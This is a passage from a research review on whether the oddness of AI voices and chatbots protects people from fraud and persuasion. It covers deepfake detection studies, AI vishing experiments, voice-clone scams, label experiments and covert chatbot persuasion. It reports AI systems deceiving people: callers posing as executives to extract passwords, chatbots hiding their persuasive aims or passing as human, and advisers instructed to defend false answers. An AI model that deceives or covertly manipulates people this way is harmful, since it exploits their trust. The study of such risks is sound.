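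Listeners also marked speech in synthetic recordings more than twice as often as in real ones, where they marked 3.6 percent of it. The researchers put the listeners' overall d′ at 0.43, which is low but not zero. The listeners evidently noticed something, but either needed strong evidence before marking speech or did not know how much of the recording to mark. A warning that an attacker was targeting users did not reliably change the listeners' accuracy.

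Yang and colleagues recorded their listeners' brain activity with EEG (electrodes on the scalp) before and after the 12 minutes of labelled stories. They measured how closely the activity followed the changing loudness of each sentence. This measure differed between human and AI speech only after the training, at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Since d′ had barely risen, Yang and colleagues conclude that the brain adapts to the difference faster than behaviour does, and they hope that better training could make use of this.

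The result from before the training is more relevant to ordinary listeners, who have had none, and it doesn't support the idea that the brain detects AI voices without the listener noticing. At that point, the listeners could distinguish the voices slightly, with a d′ of between 0.27 and 0.51 depending on the comparison, but their EEG showed no difference. The EEG difference after the training is uncertain. Two other analyses of the same recordings, one of the strength of brain rhythms and one of the pattern across electrodes, found no reliable difference before or after the training. There was also no untrained control group, so the change might have come simply from hearing hundreds of sentences.

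In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* (2024), Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues found clearer differences with a brain scanner. They taught 25 people to recognise four men by voice. The participants then heard one of the men, followed by a series of test voices, and decided each time whether the speaker was the same. They were right 87 percent of the time for real voices and 69 percent for clones. Accepting a clone as the man it imitated could count as a right answer, so the 69 percent figure does not measure how often people detected the fakes.

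Parts of the brain's auditory cortex were more active for the clones, whether participants were judging the speaker or the words. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was less active when they tried to match a clone to a speaker. Roswandowitz and colleagues suggest that real voices are socially rewarding and that the weaker response to clones may indicate resistance to the fake.

But this signal was not hidden from participants either. They also said that the clones sounded less natural, less likeable and less trustworthy. The clones were made with software from 2018 and had audible flaws. The larger the difference participants reported in naturalness and likeability, the more their auditory cortex distinguished clones from real voices. Trustworthiness ratings showed no such link. People often slow down after a mistake they have registered, even unconsciously, but participants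 did not slow down after wrong answers about clones.

It is also unclear what the auditory cortex was responding to. Roswandowitz and colleagues caution that other alterations to a voice, natural or artificial, might produce the same pattern. If so, hearing a friend with a heavy cold could produce it too. A difference in brain activity shows that the brain registers some difference between two sounds, but not that it warns the listener of deception.

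An unconscious signal, even if real, would protect people only if it changed what they did. Yang and colleagues' listeners had to choose between "human" and "AI" after each sentence, so even a vague hunch could have helped them, but they still did poorly. A hunch that doesn't help people whose only task is to identify AI voices is unlikely to help someone who is also worrying about her bank account. It might still make her a little less willing to stay on the line, whatever she believed about the caller. The listeners did rate how willing they were to go on talking to each speaker, but Yang and colleagues did not analyse those ratings.

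## Whether suspicion stops people from complying with a caller

People who doubt a caller often do what the caller asks anyway. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had an AI caller ask 240 people for confidential information ("vishing" is phishing by voice). At least 81 of them gave it away and later said they had suspected early on that they were talking to a machine. This counts against the third premise of the protection argument, that lower trust changes what people do. Suspicion helps when it leads someone to check who is calling, but people can make the same check without feeling uneasy.

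### An AI caller and 240 secretaries

The participants played the secretary of a fictional company and took three calls, all from AI voices. Two callers asked for harmless details, such as a delivery address. The third asked for confidential information. It posed as the head of a partner firm who urgently needed the director's private number, as a technician who needed the secretary's password for a compulsory update, or as a personnel officer who needed her social security number for an audit. Participants did not know that the callers were machines or that one of them was dishonest.

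The researchers divided 240 people into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. In all, 124 people (52 percent) gave the secret away.

| Warning | Director's number | Social security number | Password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only to behave professionally | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 |
| Keep sensitive information from unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 |
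| The same, with examples of such information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 |
| The same, and fraudsters have already targeted the company by phone | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 |

Every group heard the same kind of voices, so eeriness did not cause the drop from 46 to 20. The general warning hardly protected the director's number. Disclosure fell only when the researchers listed direct phone numbers among the things to keep secret. Many participants had probably not realised that the number was confidential, and they could not have learned this from an odd voice.

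Before revealing that the callers were machines, the researchers asked participants what they thought of them. Thirty percent noticed something unusual in the voice or manner of speaking, while more than 40 percent called it pleasant or professional. Most (83 percent) noticed at least some moments that felt scripted or unnatural. But only 21 percent reported any negative emotion, such as frustration, so noticing something odd seldom upset them much.

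Once they knew the truth, 135 participants said they had suspected an AI from the beginning, and another 62 said they had after a few exchanges. Figueiredo and colleagues do not report how many of these 197 people gave away the secret, but their totals imply a minimum:

197 + 124 − 240 = 81

At least 81 of the 124 disclosures of the secret came from people who had suspected an AI early on, since only 43 people had not.

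The figure depends on people's memories, and people who have just learned that a caller was a machine may overstate how soon they guessed. Some may also have become suspicious only after the dishonest call ended. And those who suspected a machine may not have suspected fraud, since honest companies use automated callers too.

A few comments show doubt more directly. One participant, who had given away the director's number, wrote that the IT company they worked for never gives out that number, then added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing." Another found the voices "a little odd". The researchers count this participant among those who kept the secret, although the comment also describes giving out the director's number.

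### What the link with credibility shows

Participants who gave the secret away rated the callers as more credible than the others did. The researchers compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs everyone who disclosed with everyone who did not. Its result, U, can be turned into the share of pairs in which the person who disclosed gave the higher rating, with ties counting as half:

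U ÷ (124 × 116) = 9,183.5 ÷ 14,384 ≈ 0.64

If credibility and disclosure were unrelated, the share would be about 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.67 for how comfortable people felt sharing information and 0.61 for how realistic they found the voice, which are modest differences.

These results are consistent with distrust making people refuse, but there are other explanations. Participants rated the callers afterwards, and those who had just revealed a password had a motive to remember the caller as credible. The warnings could also have made people both more suspicious and more discreet, which would produce a correlation even if suspicion had no effect on compliance. The questions were also about "the caller", although every participant had spoken to three.

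Researchers would have to give half the participants a worse voice reading the same words to find out whether an eerie voice protects people. The same team later ran a smaller comparison that comes closer to that test. A professional hacker, using their own voice, tried to get the social security number from 20 people who had received the strongest warning. Ten gave it away, compared with 8 of the 20 who had heard the AI. If the synthetic voice had made people more cautious, the human should have done much better. But with groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points in the AI's favour to 40 in the human's.

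Longer calls succeeded less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice a fraud, which would support Barrington and colleagues' advice to keep a suspicious caller talking. But the shorter calls could equally have been short because people complied at once and the caller had no reason to stay on the line.

Role-play limits all these results. The secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by revealing them, and they may have been freer with the company's password than they would be with their own. But they had all signed up for studies that might deceive them, and the last group had practically been told that a fraudster would call. The invented secrets would tend to raise compliance and the forewarning to lower it, so the 52 percent is not an estimate of what would happen in a real office. The experiment also left out fear,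 because nobody believed that a job or a relative was in danger.

Two 2026 experiments also used scam calls but did not measure compliance. Bhatti and colleagues wanted to avoid distressing listeners, so they used clips without requests for personal details or any action. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a simulated call about a criminal investigation, which participants knew might be a scam or a real notice from a prosecutor's office. Two groups received AI-generated alerts and a third did not. The researchers asked whether participants believed each statement was part of a scam and whether they intended to end the call. Intending to hang up is closer to behaviour than a trust rating, but people who know the call is simulated can hang up without worrying that the prosecutor is real.

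### Two companies and two families

People targeted by real scams have something to lose. In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received messages about a secret acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes the episode, citing unnamed people familiar with it. The messages came from an unfamiliar number with a different profile picture. A caller then imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent convincingly and asked for help with a currency transaction. The executive became suspicious, and more so when he noticed slightly mechanical intonations. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, at which point the caller hung up.

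This is the best real example of the weak version of the protection argument, in which an odd voice prompts a useful check. But the executive had already noticed an unknown number and a strange request before the voice made him suspicious, and he might well have asked his question without hearing anything mechanical. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the question with preventing the loss, rather than his noticing the odd voice.

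An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup also became suspicious, but still sent scammers about $25.6 million. He received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the British head office, and first took it for a phishing email, according to the University of Hong Kong notice *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). Then he joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance director and other staff. Police said he felt reassured because they "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized", the design magazine Dezeen reports. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office, according to Prakash's *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024).

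He had good reasons for doubt before he heard anyone speak, but the imitation reassured him because he recognized the voices and faces. Good imitations can reassure people who are already suspicious, and an argument based only on the warnings people get from bad imitations leaves this out.

Criminals use the same method on families. In October 2026, WFMD's *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) reported that Deborah Del Mastro answered the phone and heard what sounded like her terrified daughter. The fake kidnapping lasted five hours and cost her $5,400, according to 600 WREC's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026). Two months earlier, an Ontario woman had lost more than $12,000 to a caller she took for her brother, as Foran (2026) reports in *‘It sounded like my brother’*. Victims can say that a voice sounded like a relative's but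 not how it was produced, and over a bad line a sobbing stranger might be almost as convincing as a clone.

Such stories can't show how often suspicion stops people from complying, because newspapers report spectacular losses and clever escapes. They never report on people who think a caller sounds strange and hang up, and there may be many of them.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the losses. "Distress scams", in which fraudsters clone the voice of a relative supposedly in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, or about 0.6 percent.

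That is the only category that counts voice cloning separately. Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-assisted fraud by people posing as executives or other business contacts, but iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that this figure combines losses from cloned voices and AI-written emails. The Ferrari and Arup frauds would have belonged in this business category.

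All these totals include only cases in which the victim reported AI, so they exclude voice clones that victims didn't notice. They may also include some human impostors whom victims mistook for machines. But the gap between $5 million and $632 million is so large that voice cloning of relatives is probably a small part of reported AI fraud.

In many of the costlier frauds, the victim may suspect nothing. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78 percent did not know they were being cheated. The scammers build trust over weeks or months, often through written messages, and a victim who enjoys the conversation feels no unease.

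### Why doubt gives way

A person can comply with a caller she hardly believes, and not necessarily because she is foolish. Let p be the probability that the call is a fraud, L what she loses by obeying a fraudster, and C what she loses by refusing a genuine caller. If she can only obey or refuse, she does better to refuse when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a caller demands $5,400 from a mother for her daughter's release, and she is 95 percent sure that the kidnapping is fake. Refusing saves her $5,130 on average (0.95 × $5,400) but carries a 5 percent risk of leaving her daughter with real kidnappers. Refusing is the better choice only if she values her daughter's safety at less than $102,600 ($5,130 ÷ 0.05), so she pays even though she thinks the call is almost certainly a lie. If the voice sounded slightly stranger, she might be 97 percent sure, and she would still pay.

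Few people do sums during such a call, but the inequality helps to explain what fraudsters say. Authority raises C, as it did for the clerk who paid because he feared refusing a real director. Politeness raises it too, if only a little, and a little is enough when L seems small. The secretary who gives out a phone number risks nothing of her own, whereas refusing means being rude to an important man in a hurry. In the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, 35 percent of participants said they had "felt somewhat obliged or interested" when deciding whether to share information, more than gave any other answer. (The option unhelpfully combines two quite different motives.)

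Urgency works differently, by making it seem that the only choices are to obey or refuse. If the mother can ring her daughter first, she no longer has to decide how much a 5 percent risk is worth. If she values the few minutes this takes at $5, ringing her daughter is worthwhile when p × $5,400 is more than $5, where p is the chance of fraud. That means any chance above about 1 in 1,000. Any unexpected demand for money carries a higher chance of fraud than that, however natural the caller sounds.

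Fraudsters therefore try to make checking seem risky or improper. The messages to the Ferrari executive asked for "utmost discretion", and the one to Arup's employee concerned a confidential transaction, so asking a colleague would have meant breaking a confidence. A kidnapping story is even more effective, because the victim may fear that hanging up will get her daughter hurt.

### Checks that work without a feeling

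Arup's employee may well have thought of the video call as a check, but it failed because the fraudsters had arranged the call. A check has to go through a channel the caller did not choose, such as a number already in the victim's phone. SecureWorld warns that even calling back on a "known" number is no longer reliable. That is right if the caller supplied the number, but cloning a director's voice does not let a fraudster answer the director's phone.

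A question is a good test of a caller if the person asking knows the answer and the caller cannot look it up. The Ferrari executive's question about a recent book met both conditions. One of the secretaries in the experiment asked whether the caller knew the name of the company's director, and ended the call when the AI made one up. Another participant asked for the caller's full name and email address. The AI made those up too, but the participant had nothing to check them against.

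Families can agree on a question or password in advance. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences and recommends a safe word. An agreed word also makes the check less awkward, because a father can ask for it as a family rule without accusing his son of being an impostor. But a frightened person has to remember both the word and the rule to ask for it.

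In an office, the simplest check is to make the caller use another route. Of the 116 participants who kept the secret, 48 offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for the request by email instead of refusing outright. The AI then hung up. An honest partner could have sent the email, so this response only delays genuine callers, and a secretary can use it without deciding whether she believes the caller.

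*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 who lived in an independent living facility. Many already contacted relatives directly when a message seemed suspicious, and said they would do the same with a deepfake. This depends on noticing that something is wrong, which the researchers note may become harder as the technology improves. Some participants followed younger relatives' advice to ignore unknown callers, and missed urgent medical messages as a result.

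Checking callers based on what they ask for avoids both problems. The woman in the earlier example, judging 1,000 calls by ear, would suspect about 362 callers and still miss 3 of the 10 fakes. Suppose instead that she checks every caller who asks for money or a password, and that 30 do, including all 10 fakes. Those 30 checks, if reliable, would catch every fake, even if none of the voices sounded odd.

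## Whether knowing that it is a machine weakens persuasion

Even if the eerie feeling does nothing by itself, it could help people by revealing that they are dealing with a machine. How much this would help depends on what the machine is being used for. Most experiments have found that knowing AI wrote an argument makes little difference to how much it persuades people. The knowledge matters more when a machine is used to gain someone's friendship, cooperation or money, and it can stop a fraud altogether if the fraud depends on the victim believing that they are dealing with a particular person.

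### Labels on written arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans to read an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was almost no difference between the AI label and no label.

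Readers had not simply ignored the label. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought that AI was the author. The label therefore changed what about 64 readers in 100 believed. At the far end of the margin of error, it could have reduced persuasion by 1.73 points compared with no label. If it did so only by changing those readers' beliefs, then knowing about the AI took away at most

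1.73 ÷ (0.946 − 0.31) ≈ 2.7 points

of the nearly 10 by which the arguments moved people.

Some features of the experiment may have kept the effect small. Calling the AI an "expert" could have offset some distrust, and the arguments relied on evidence, which readers may judge without much thought about the author. However, the arguments moved older participants about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

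Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Changes in people's own views, which Gallegos and colleagues measured, are therefore a better guide to persuasion than ratings of the source.

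### Labels in conversation

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested AI labels by having 1,500 British adults each chat with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The study ran in the week before an EU duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI took effect. One group saw no label, a second saw an AI label before and throughout the chat, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim.

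| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, but 98 to 99 percent of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. The experiment can't show what would happen to someone who believed the chatbot was a person.

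To test whether people are harder to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine, researchers have to deceive participants. Two teams have done this with chatbots that argued against people's unfounded beliefs, and they got different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people that they were talking either to an AI or to an "expert". Participants' confidence in the belief fell about as much in both groups. Afterwards, only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described a human partner and 21 percent suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

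*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate deception in a study of 554 people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The researchers introduced the chatbot to some of them as a person, such as a communication student, and added delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in the theory fell by 13 points out of 100 among those who were told the chatbot was a person, but by only 7 among those who knew they were debating an AI. Participants also thought the supposed human was more neutral. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would be more persuasive when presented as an AI, because they expected people to feel less threatened by a machine.

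The study by Ballot and colleagues is the strongest evidence that arguments persuade people less when they know a machine is making them, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The study excluded 87 people who did not believe that their partner was human, almost a third of the group meant to believe it, so those who remained may have been the most trusting. With the 87 included, the group's average fall would have been about 11 points if they had responded like the people who knew about the AI, and just under 9 if none of them had changed their minds. The lower figure is close enough to the 7-point fall among people who knew about the AI that the difference could be chance.

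The chatbot was also arguing against false beliefs. Whatever protection the AI label gave, it helped people resist a correction.

### What the machine wants

The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed to their third group cut the chatbot's influence in half. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result with a few sentences warning some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48 percent, and it worked about as well whether or not it mentioned which side the chatbot would take.

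The warning made participants harder to persuade, but it had no significant effect on how much they trusted generative AI in general. According to the protection argument, their resistance should have come from distrust. A more pointed warning may reduce both persuasion and trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who heard that a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots slightly less.

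Warnings about motive do not always work. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were told that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and the warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. The AI was much less persuasive when it was told to argue without evidence. People may care less about a speaker's motive in disputes about facts than in disputes about policy, though nobody has compared the two directly.

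Even where such warnings do work, an eerie voice is a poor substitute for one, because it gives no clue to the speaker's motive.

### Hidden motives and hidden machines

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform that 3,160 American voters used for twelve weeks. The chatbot behaved ordinarily for the first four weeks. For the next eight, it secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

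The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

These figures don't measure how persuasive machines are when they pass for people, because all the participants knew they were using a chatbot and only its purpose was hidden. They also don't show that openness makes persuasion stronger, since the two groups received very different amounts of argument. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the message. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically devoted about 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

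Hidden persuasion worked better when the conversation was sure to happen. Earlier in the same project, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to favour social media in about half of cases. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation about basic income, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

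The result from the open conversation matters more to the protection argument. People knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and afterwards they rated it as far more intent on persuading them than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs. The chatbot still changed many of their minds. A chatbot can therefore keep most of its influence even when people recognise that it is a machine and that it is trying to persuade them.

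AI is now more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could persuade British participants on policy questions. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21.

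Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess. Many probably guessed, because the AI sent replies of almost 300 words in under a second. The researchers also tested a version that wrote as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Participants rated it 7.5 points out of 100 more human-like, but it was about 4 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. At that length and speed, it could make only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and seeming more human did not make up for the difference.

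Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and those whose partner made a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think that it had lied. Someone who knows that a machine made 37 claims still has to work out which are wrong. Most of the persuasive effect faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but it may only have to last a day to change a donation or a vote.

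### Closeness, cooperation and sales

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied friendship instead of argument in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer a series of questions that can become quite personal. In their study, 492 students in Germany typed their answers and read a partner's, which either other students or Google's PaLM 2 language model had written in advance. When participants believed that the partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions produced more closeness than the human-written ones, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85 on a nine-point scale. The AI's answers revealed more about an invented life, and people felt closer to partners who revealed more.

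Telling people that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. People also put in less effort, writing 182 words on average instead of 198. The AI's advantage over humans was not significantly smaller under the AI label, so the data do not firmly support the "only" in the paper's full title, which says that AI did better "only when labelled as human". Closeness still grew by about a point during the exchange when people thought they were talking to an AI.

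Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, found no such penalty when they showed 307 people a dating profile with ten AI-written answers. Closeness and intimate interest did not differ significantly between the human and AI labels. But these participants only read a profile, whereas Kleinert and colleagues' participants had to confide in their partner.

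Two older experiments found larger effects on behaviour. In the first, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*). A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When customers learned at the start that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 percent. These customers were curt, their calls were shorter, and they thought the chatbot knew less and cared less. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came late in the call. It was also smaller if the customer had used AI before, so it may well have shrunk since 2019.

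Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. In each round, a player earns more by refusing to cooperate, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both refuse. The researchers lied to about half of the participants about what their partner was. People cooperated in 46 percent of decisions with bots and 41 percent with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less often when they thought their partner was a bot, which was enough to cancel the bot's advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human had practically no effect.

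### Arguments and relationships

A label may weaken rapport and people's willingness to deal with a machine more than it weakens the force of facts and arguments, which would explain most of these results. The quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. But most people value affection less if nobody feels it, and cooperating in a game is risky if the other player can't be expected to cooperate in return.

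Ballot and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit the idea that AI labels weaken arguments much less than they weaken relationships. Their chatbot argued from evidence, yet the label reduced its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the label reduced closeness by about 0.24.

Labels may matter whenever people have to take something on trust. People can't check a string of claims about vaccine trials during a short chat, so they have to decide whether the speaker is neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is more personal to people than the usual conspiracy theories, and that people have become warier of AI. But Boissin and colleagues' participants couldn't check everything they heard either, and the label made no difference to them. The distinction between arguments and relationships is therefore a tendency with at least one large exception.

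The experiments on arguments may also understate the effect of a label in daily life. Gallegos and colleagues' participants had agreed to read a message, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas a customer on the telephone can hang up. If a label makes people leave, it protects them from arguments that would have persuaded them, but they also miss any good advice. Luo and colleagues report that hang-ups alone do not explain the fall in purchases, so the label must also have affected customers who stayed.

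### Manipulation that needs a human disguise

Impersonating a person depends most directly on hiding the machine. A mother who knows that software is producing her daughter's sobs has no reason to pay a ransom, whether or not she finds the voice eerie. Recognising the machine would not protect her from a fraudster posing as a bank's automated telephone line, because she would already expect a machine.

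Romance fraud depends only partly on passing a machine off as a person. A man who sends money for his fiancée's plane ticket has to believe that she exists. Kleinert and colleagues warn that AI's skill at building closeness could help people who want to create such false attachments. But their participants also grew closer to a partner they believed to be an AI, though less so. A company could exploit a user's attachment to a companion chatbot without pretending it is human, for instance by charging more to continue the relationship.

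False consensus depends on how many people seem to hold a view. Gallegos and colleagues mention the danger that a small group could flood social media with AI-written posts and distort how much support a policy seems to have. Suppose that 20 residents comment on a plan for a new road, 5 of them in favour, and someone then adds 80 favourable comments from bots. Support now appears to be 85 percent, although only 25 percent of the residents who commented want the road. A reader who could pick out the bots would see the real figure, even if the bots' arguments were as persuasive as anyone else's. Most readers are poor at picking out bots themselves, so they would need labels. Labels on text could probably do the most good here, but the experiments on them tested single messages and conversations, which can't show whether labels correct a false impression of public support.

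Much other manipulation does not depend on hiding that the speaker is a machine. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 people shopped online, some of them with chatbots that steered them towards sponsored products. The chatbots were highly effective at this, and most shoppers did not notice the steering. Disclosures like those on existing shopping sites did not do enough to make them aware of it. A chatbot that truthfully introduces itself as an AI can still recommend whatever earns its owner the most or leave out inconvenient facts, and some users will rely on it more than they would on a person.

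## Whether distrust falls on the wrong answers

There is no good evidence that an AI's awkward manner helps people spot its wrong answers. People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but mainly when somebody tells them afterwards whether its advice was right. Otherwise they respond to confidence, friendliness and flattery, which are poor guides to accuracy. This counts against the fourth premise of the protection argument, that eeriness makes people distrust bad advice more than good advice.

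### Distrusting everything and distrusting the right things

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 pieces of advice, and 80 of them are right. The table compares three ways of using the advice.

| What the user follows | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Share of followed advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of everything | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 50% of everything | 40 | 10 | 80% |
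| 75% of the right advice, 20% of the wrong | 60 | 4 | 94% |

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 pieces of advice, of which 20 are wrong. If its manner makes her uneasy and she follows a random 50 percent of the advice instead of a random 80 percent, she avoids 6 wrong pieces on average and loses 24 right ones. She gains from this only if a wrong piece harms her more than four times as much as a right one helps. But then the advice harms her on average, and she would do better still to ignore all of it. If wrong advice does less harm than that, she would do best to follow all of it.

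The selective user in the last row follows 4 fewer right pieces of advice than the first user and 12 fewer wrong ones. She is better off than the first user if following a wrong piece does more than a third as much harm as following a right one does good. Her sensitivity (d′), measured here for telling right advice from wrong rather than real voices from artificial ones, is about 1.5, and the other two users' is 0.

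The uneasy user would lose less by checking advice she doubts than by ignoring it, but she would still check four right answers for every wrong one.

### Advisers that were always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people become selective in their trust with experience. Participants in their four experiments answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth would be smoother if they were the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

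The researchers decided which answer the adviser would argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always defended the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often advisers changed participants' minds in that conversation.

| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
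|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI adviser | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI adviser | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI adviser | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI adviser | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one that the participant had been unsure about, which partly explains the high figures. In the third, 420 students ended with the question they had been most confidently right about, so the adviser had to talk them out of a correct answer. Among students who learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful adviser succeeded 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the helpful adviser succeeded 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, even though it had been wrong in every earlier conversation. These students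 had not become warier of the unhelpful adviser, but the ten-point difference could easily be chance and does not show that they preferred it.

Even the helpful adviser was wrong in that last conversation. Of the students who had seen it proved right four times, two-thirds gave up a correct answer on its advice. Feedback had led them to trust the adviser according to its record, but that record was misleading. Investment fraudsters build trust in the same way when they pay out small early profits.

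People noticed some of the falsehoods. Among students who received no feedback in the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but only 48 percent when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had faced the unhelpful adviser trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, someone who senses that one answer is wrong may not become more careful with the next.

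Resistance to falsehood also depended on how confident people were. Across the experiments, when participants were 90 percent sure of their original answer, the AI was about 17 points more successful with true claims than with false ones. When they were 50 percent sure, the difference was about 1 point. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so the 1-point difference is probably closer to everyday use.

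The participants had little reason to try hard, because the researchers did not pay them for correct answers. Most were students, and all five conversations took place in one session. The unhelpful advisers were also instructed to mislead, whereas an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake might back down when challenged. People with money at stake and months of experience might learn more, if they find out which advice was wrong.

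### Flattery and recognised machines

In the fourth experiment, 263 people took advice either from OpenAI's GPT-5 or from another participant. Across five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human 65 percent of the time. The instructions called both "an advisor", but 94 percent of those who had talked to the AI correctly identified it as an AI afterwards. Recognising the AI evidently did not deter them from agreeing with it, which fits the small effect of AI labels on written arguments.

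The people who preferred the AI may have been right to. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the subject, and one wrote that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Even when defending a true answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI.

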